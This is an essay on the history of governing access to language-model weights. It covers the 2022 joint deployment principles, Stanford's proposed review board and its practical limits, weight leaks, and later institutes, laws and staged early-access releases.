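On 2 June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller companies that sold access to language models, Canada's Cohere and Israel's AI21 Labs, published a short joint statement. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) sets out three aims:

- **Prohibit misuse** such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and enforce the rules with filters, monitoring and limits on use.
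- **Reduce unintended harm** by testing models, training them to behave more safely and documenting their weaknesses.
- **Work with others** by seeking varied opinions, publishing lessons about safety and treating the workers who review a model's output with respect.

Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs hoped their principles would be useful however a developer released a model, but most of their enforcement methods work only while the model stays on the company's servers. Their joint statement has no deadlines, no minimum test scores and no one to check compliance. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft sent supportive comments.

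Liang called it an "opening move" and said on the podcast, less than two weeks later, that little had happened since. He wanted companies to commit to targets, including safety standards that a model must meet before deployment. His interviewer, Chris Potts, was uneasy about the word "misuse". He asked who would decide if he used a model to spread what he considered vital news and someone else called it spam. Liang had no firm answer and compared the problem to moderating social media.

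| Proposal | Who makes the decision | Power over published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, May 2021 | Researchers, their managers, conferences and journals | None, but a conference can restrict a paper |
| Structured access, January 2022 | The developer or a shared platform, perhaps under government rules | None, so the weights stay on a server |
| Stanford review board, May 2022 | The developer, after advice from the board | None, but the board can suggest supervised access |
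| Joint principles, June 2022 | Each company | None |

### Could the Stanford board have worked?

The board could not have bound developers who did not join. Liang and colleagues hoped to attract them with useful feedback, help from outside researchers and a way to avoid setting every standard alone. Those benefits would appeal to a company that kept its model closed but wanted some outsiders to study it. EleutherAI and Yandex already gave their weights to everyone, so they had no applications to review. The board would therefore have been better at slightly widening access to closed models than at restraining the least cautious developer, even though the first reason Liang and colleagues gave for coordinating was the danger of a single unsafe release.

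The review board also could not recall weights from an approved researcher. The LLaMA leak showed this risk in 2023, and Solaiman describes an earlier case in which Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI began a staged release. *Deployment Corrections*, an IAPS plan for restricting models after an incident, excludes open models such as BLOOM because such restrictions are largely unenforceable for them. The Stanford proposal's best answer was supervised access on the developer's machines, which makes it similar to Shevlane's.

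Developers could also capture the board, since the company would be one of the reviewers and make the final decision. To guard against this, Liang and colleagues relied on a mixed membership and on publicity when a company rejected the board's advice. Potts suggested to Liang that even academic members might hesitate to offend large companies, which often hire their students and fund their work. Liang called this a tough question and said his centre would first report a fault to the company privately, as security researchers do, and could criticise the company publicly if it failed to act.

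Review also takes time. More than 4,500 people and institutions applied for OPT-175B in its first 12 weeks. If three people had spent two hours each on every application, review would have taken 27,000 hours, or about 56 people working full-time for those 12 weeks. A required proposal would have discouraged casual applicants, and the authors wanted to keep proposals short and start small. Partnership on AI nevertheless warned that, under its own recommendations, review might move more slowly than research and people might place too much trust in a project because reviewers had approved it.

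As with Meta's screening, people without an institutional affiliation were the most likely to miss out on access. Anyone could have answered the board's public call for proposals, but a university laboratory can more easily produce a clear plan, preliminary results and a polished ethics statement. Liang and colleagues suggested that applicants get early results from smaller models, which is practical only if someone has released such models without requiring a board's approval.

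Supporters of open release had a more basic objection. Phang and colleagues write that EleutherAI's early members wanted to ensure that the dangers of such models "would not be hidden behind closed doors". A board that advises companies in private could leave those dangers hidden. *LLMs, Innovation, and Capitalism*, by Li, blamed commercial interest rather than safety for the closing of models. On that view, a review board would treat a business decision as an ethical one. In 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, argued to a government agency against regulating open models on the basis of speculative risks (CDT, 2024).

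The two camps overlapped somewhat. Liang and colleagues thanked Shevlane, Solaiman, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, Yacine Jernite of BigScience and Susan Zhang of Meta for comments on their draft. They too wanted release to become more democratic, but they meant that people should decide on releases together, not simply that everyone should have a copy.

### Did anyone set up the board?

No public evidence shows that the board ever reviewed a proposal, and it probably never existed. By the end of June 2022, according to Stanford HAI's podcast *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), the centre was concentrating on the benchmarking work that became HELM. Liang said on the podcast that the centre had no staff for auditing companies' models. In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) still described the board as something Stanford "has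 proposed". Liang and Bommasani were among that paper's co-authors, so they would have known if the board had started work.

The centre later appointed an advisory board for its Foundation Model Transparency Index. Stanford HAI says the members advise on how to design and carry out the index. They do not judge requests for access.

Meanwhile, developers released models without common rules. Solaiman wrote in February 2023 that no standards body existed for releases and that nobody had the accepted role of bringing developers together. By August 2023, open release was the most common approach among publicly disclosed models, according to figures from Britain's competition regulator cited by Stanford HAI.

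### Who does the board's work now?

Companies still decide which researchers get access. Some offer free or discounted use of their APIs, but this does not give researchers the weights. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, asked policymakers to create a programme run by an independent intermediary, the part of the Stanford plan that companies had not adopted. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* made the more modest proposal that companies promise not to punish researchers who test their models in good faith. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) proposed that companies write their access procedures into their safety policies.

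After its work on research papers, the Partnership on AI turned to the release of models. Its *PAI Model Deployment Guidance* (2023), developed with Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and other organisations, recommends that developers release the most advanced models in stages and restrict access until they have shown that their safeguards are adequate. It gives separate advice on openly releasing less advanced models. In the online version, *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, developers describe their model and release plan and receive a list of suitable practices.

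The guidance is dated, in part because it treats being able to carry out commands or act directly in the world as one sign of a frontier model, and many ordinary models can now do this. The three checklists that the Partnership on AI published in November 2024 cover open release of advanced models, restricted release of frontier models and closed development of frontier models, but not frontier models with open weights. In August 2026, the organisation's page for this work listed nothing newer than November 2024.

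Government institutes have taken over some of the testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which both took their present names in 2025, test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release and with the developer's agreement. They can also test open models once the weights are public. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites two posts by the British institute, one on managing the risks of open-weight models and one on how far those models trail the leading models in hacking. These institutes have more technical staff than a volunteer board could have expected to have, but they don't decide which academics may study a company's weights.

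Laws can bind developers who would have ignored a review board. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general models to test them and reduce serious risks, even if they publish the weights. A California law signed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Both laws leave the choice between an API and open weights mainly to the developer, and neither sets up a panel to hear researchers' requests.

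Companies have also revived widening access in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares such early access with immediate public release. In its game-theoretic model, a public release gives defenders and attackers the new system at the same time, while early access leaves attackers one generation behind. The benefit depends on how much the new system improves on the last one, not on its overall capability. A developer of open weights could give defenders the same head start by delaying publication. Anthropic, however, chose its early users without review by an outside board.
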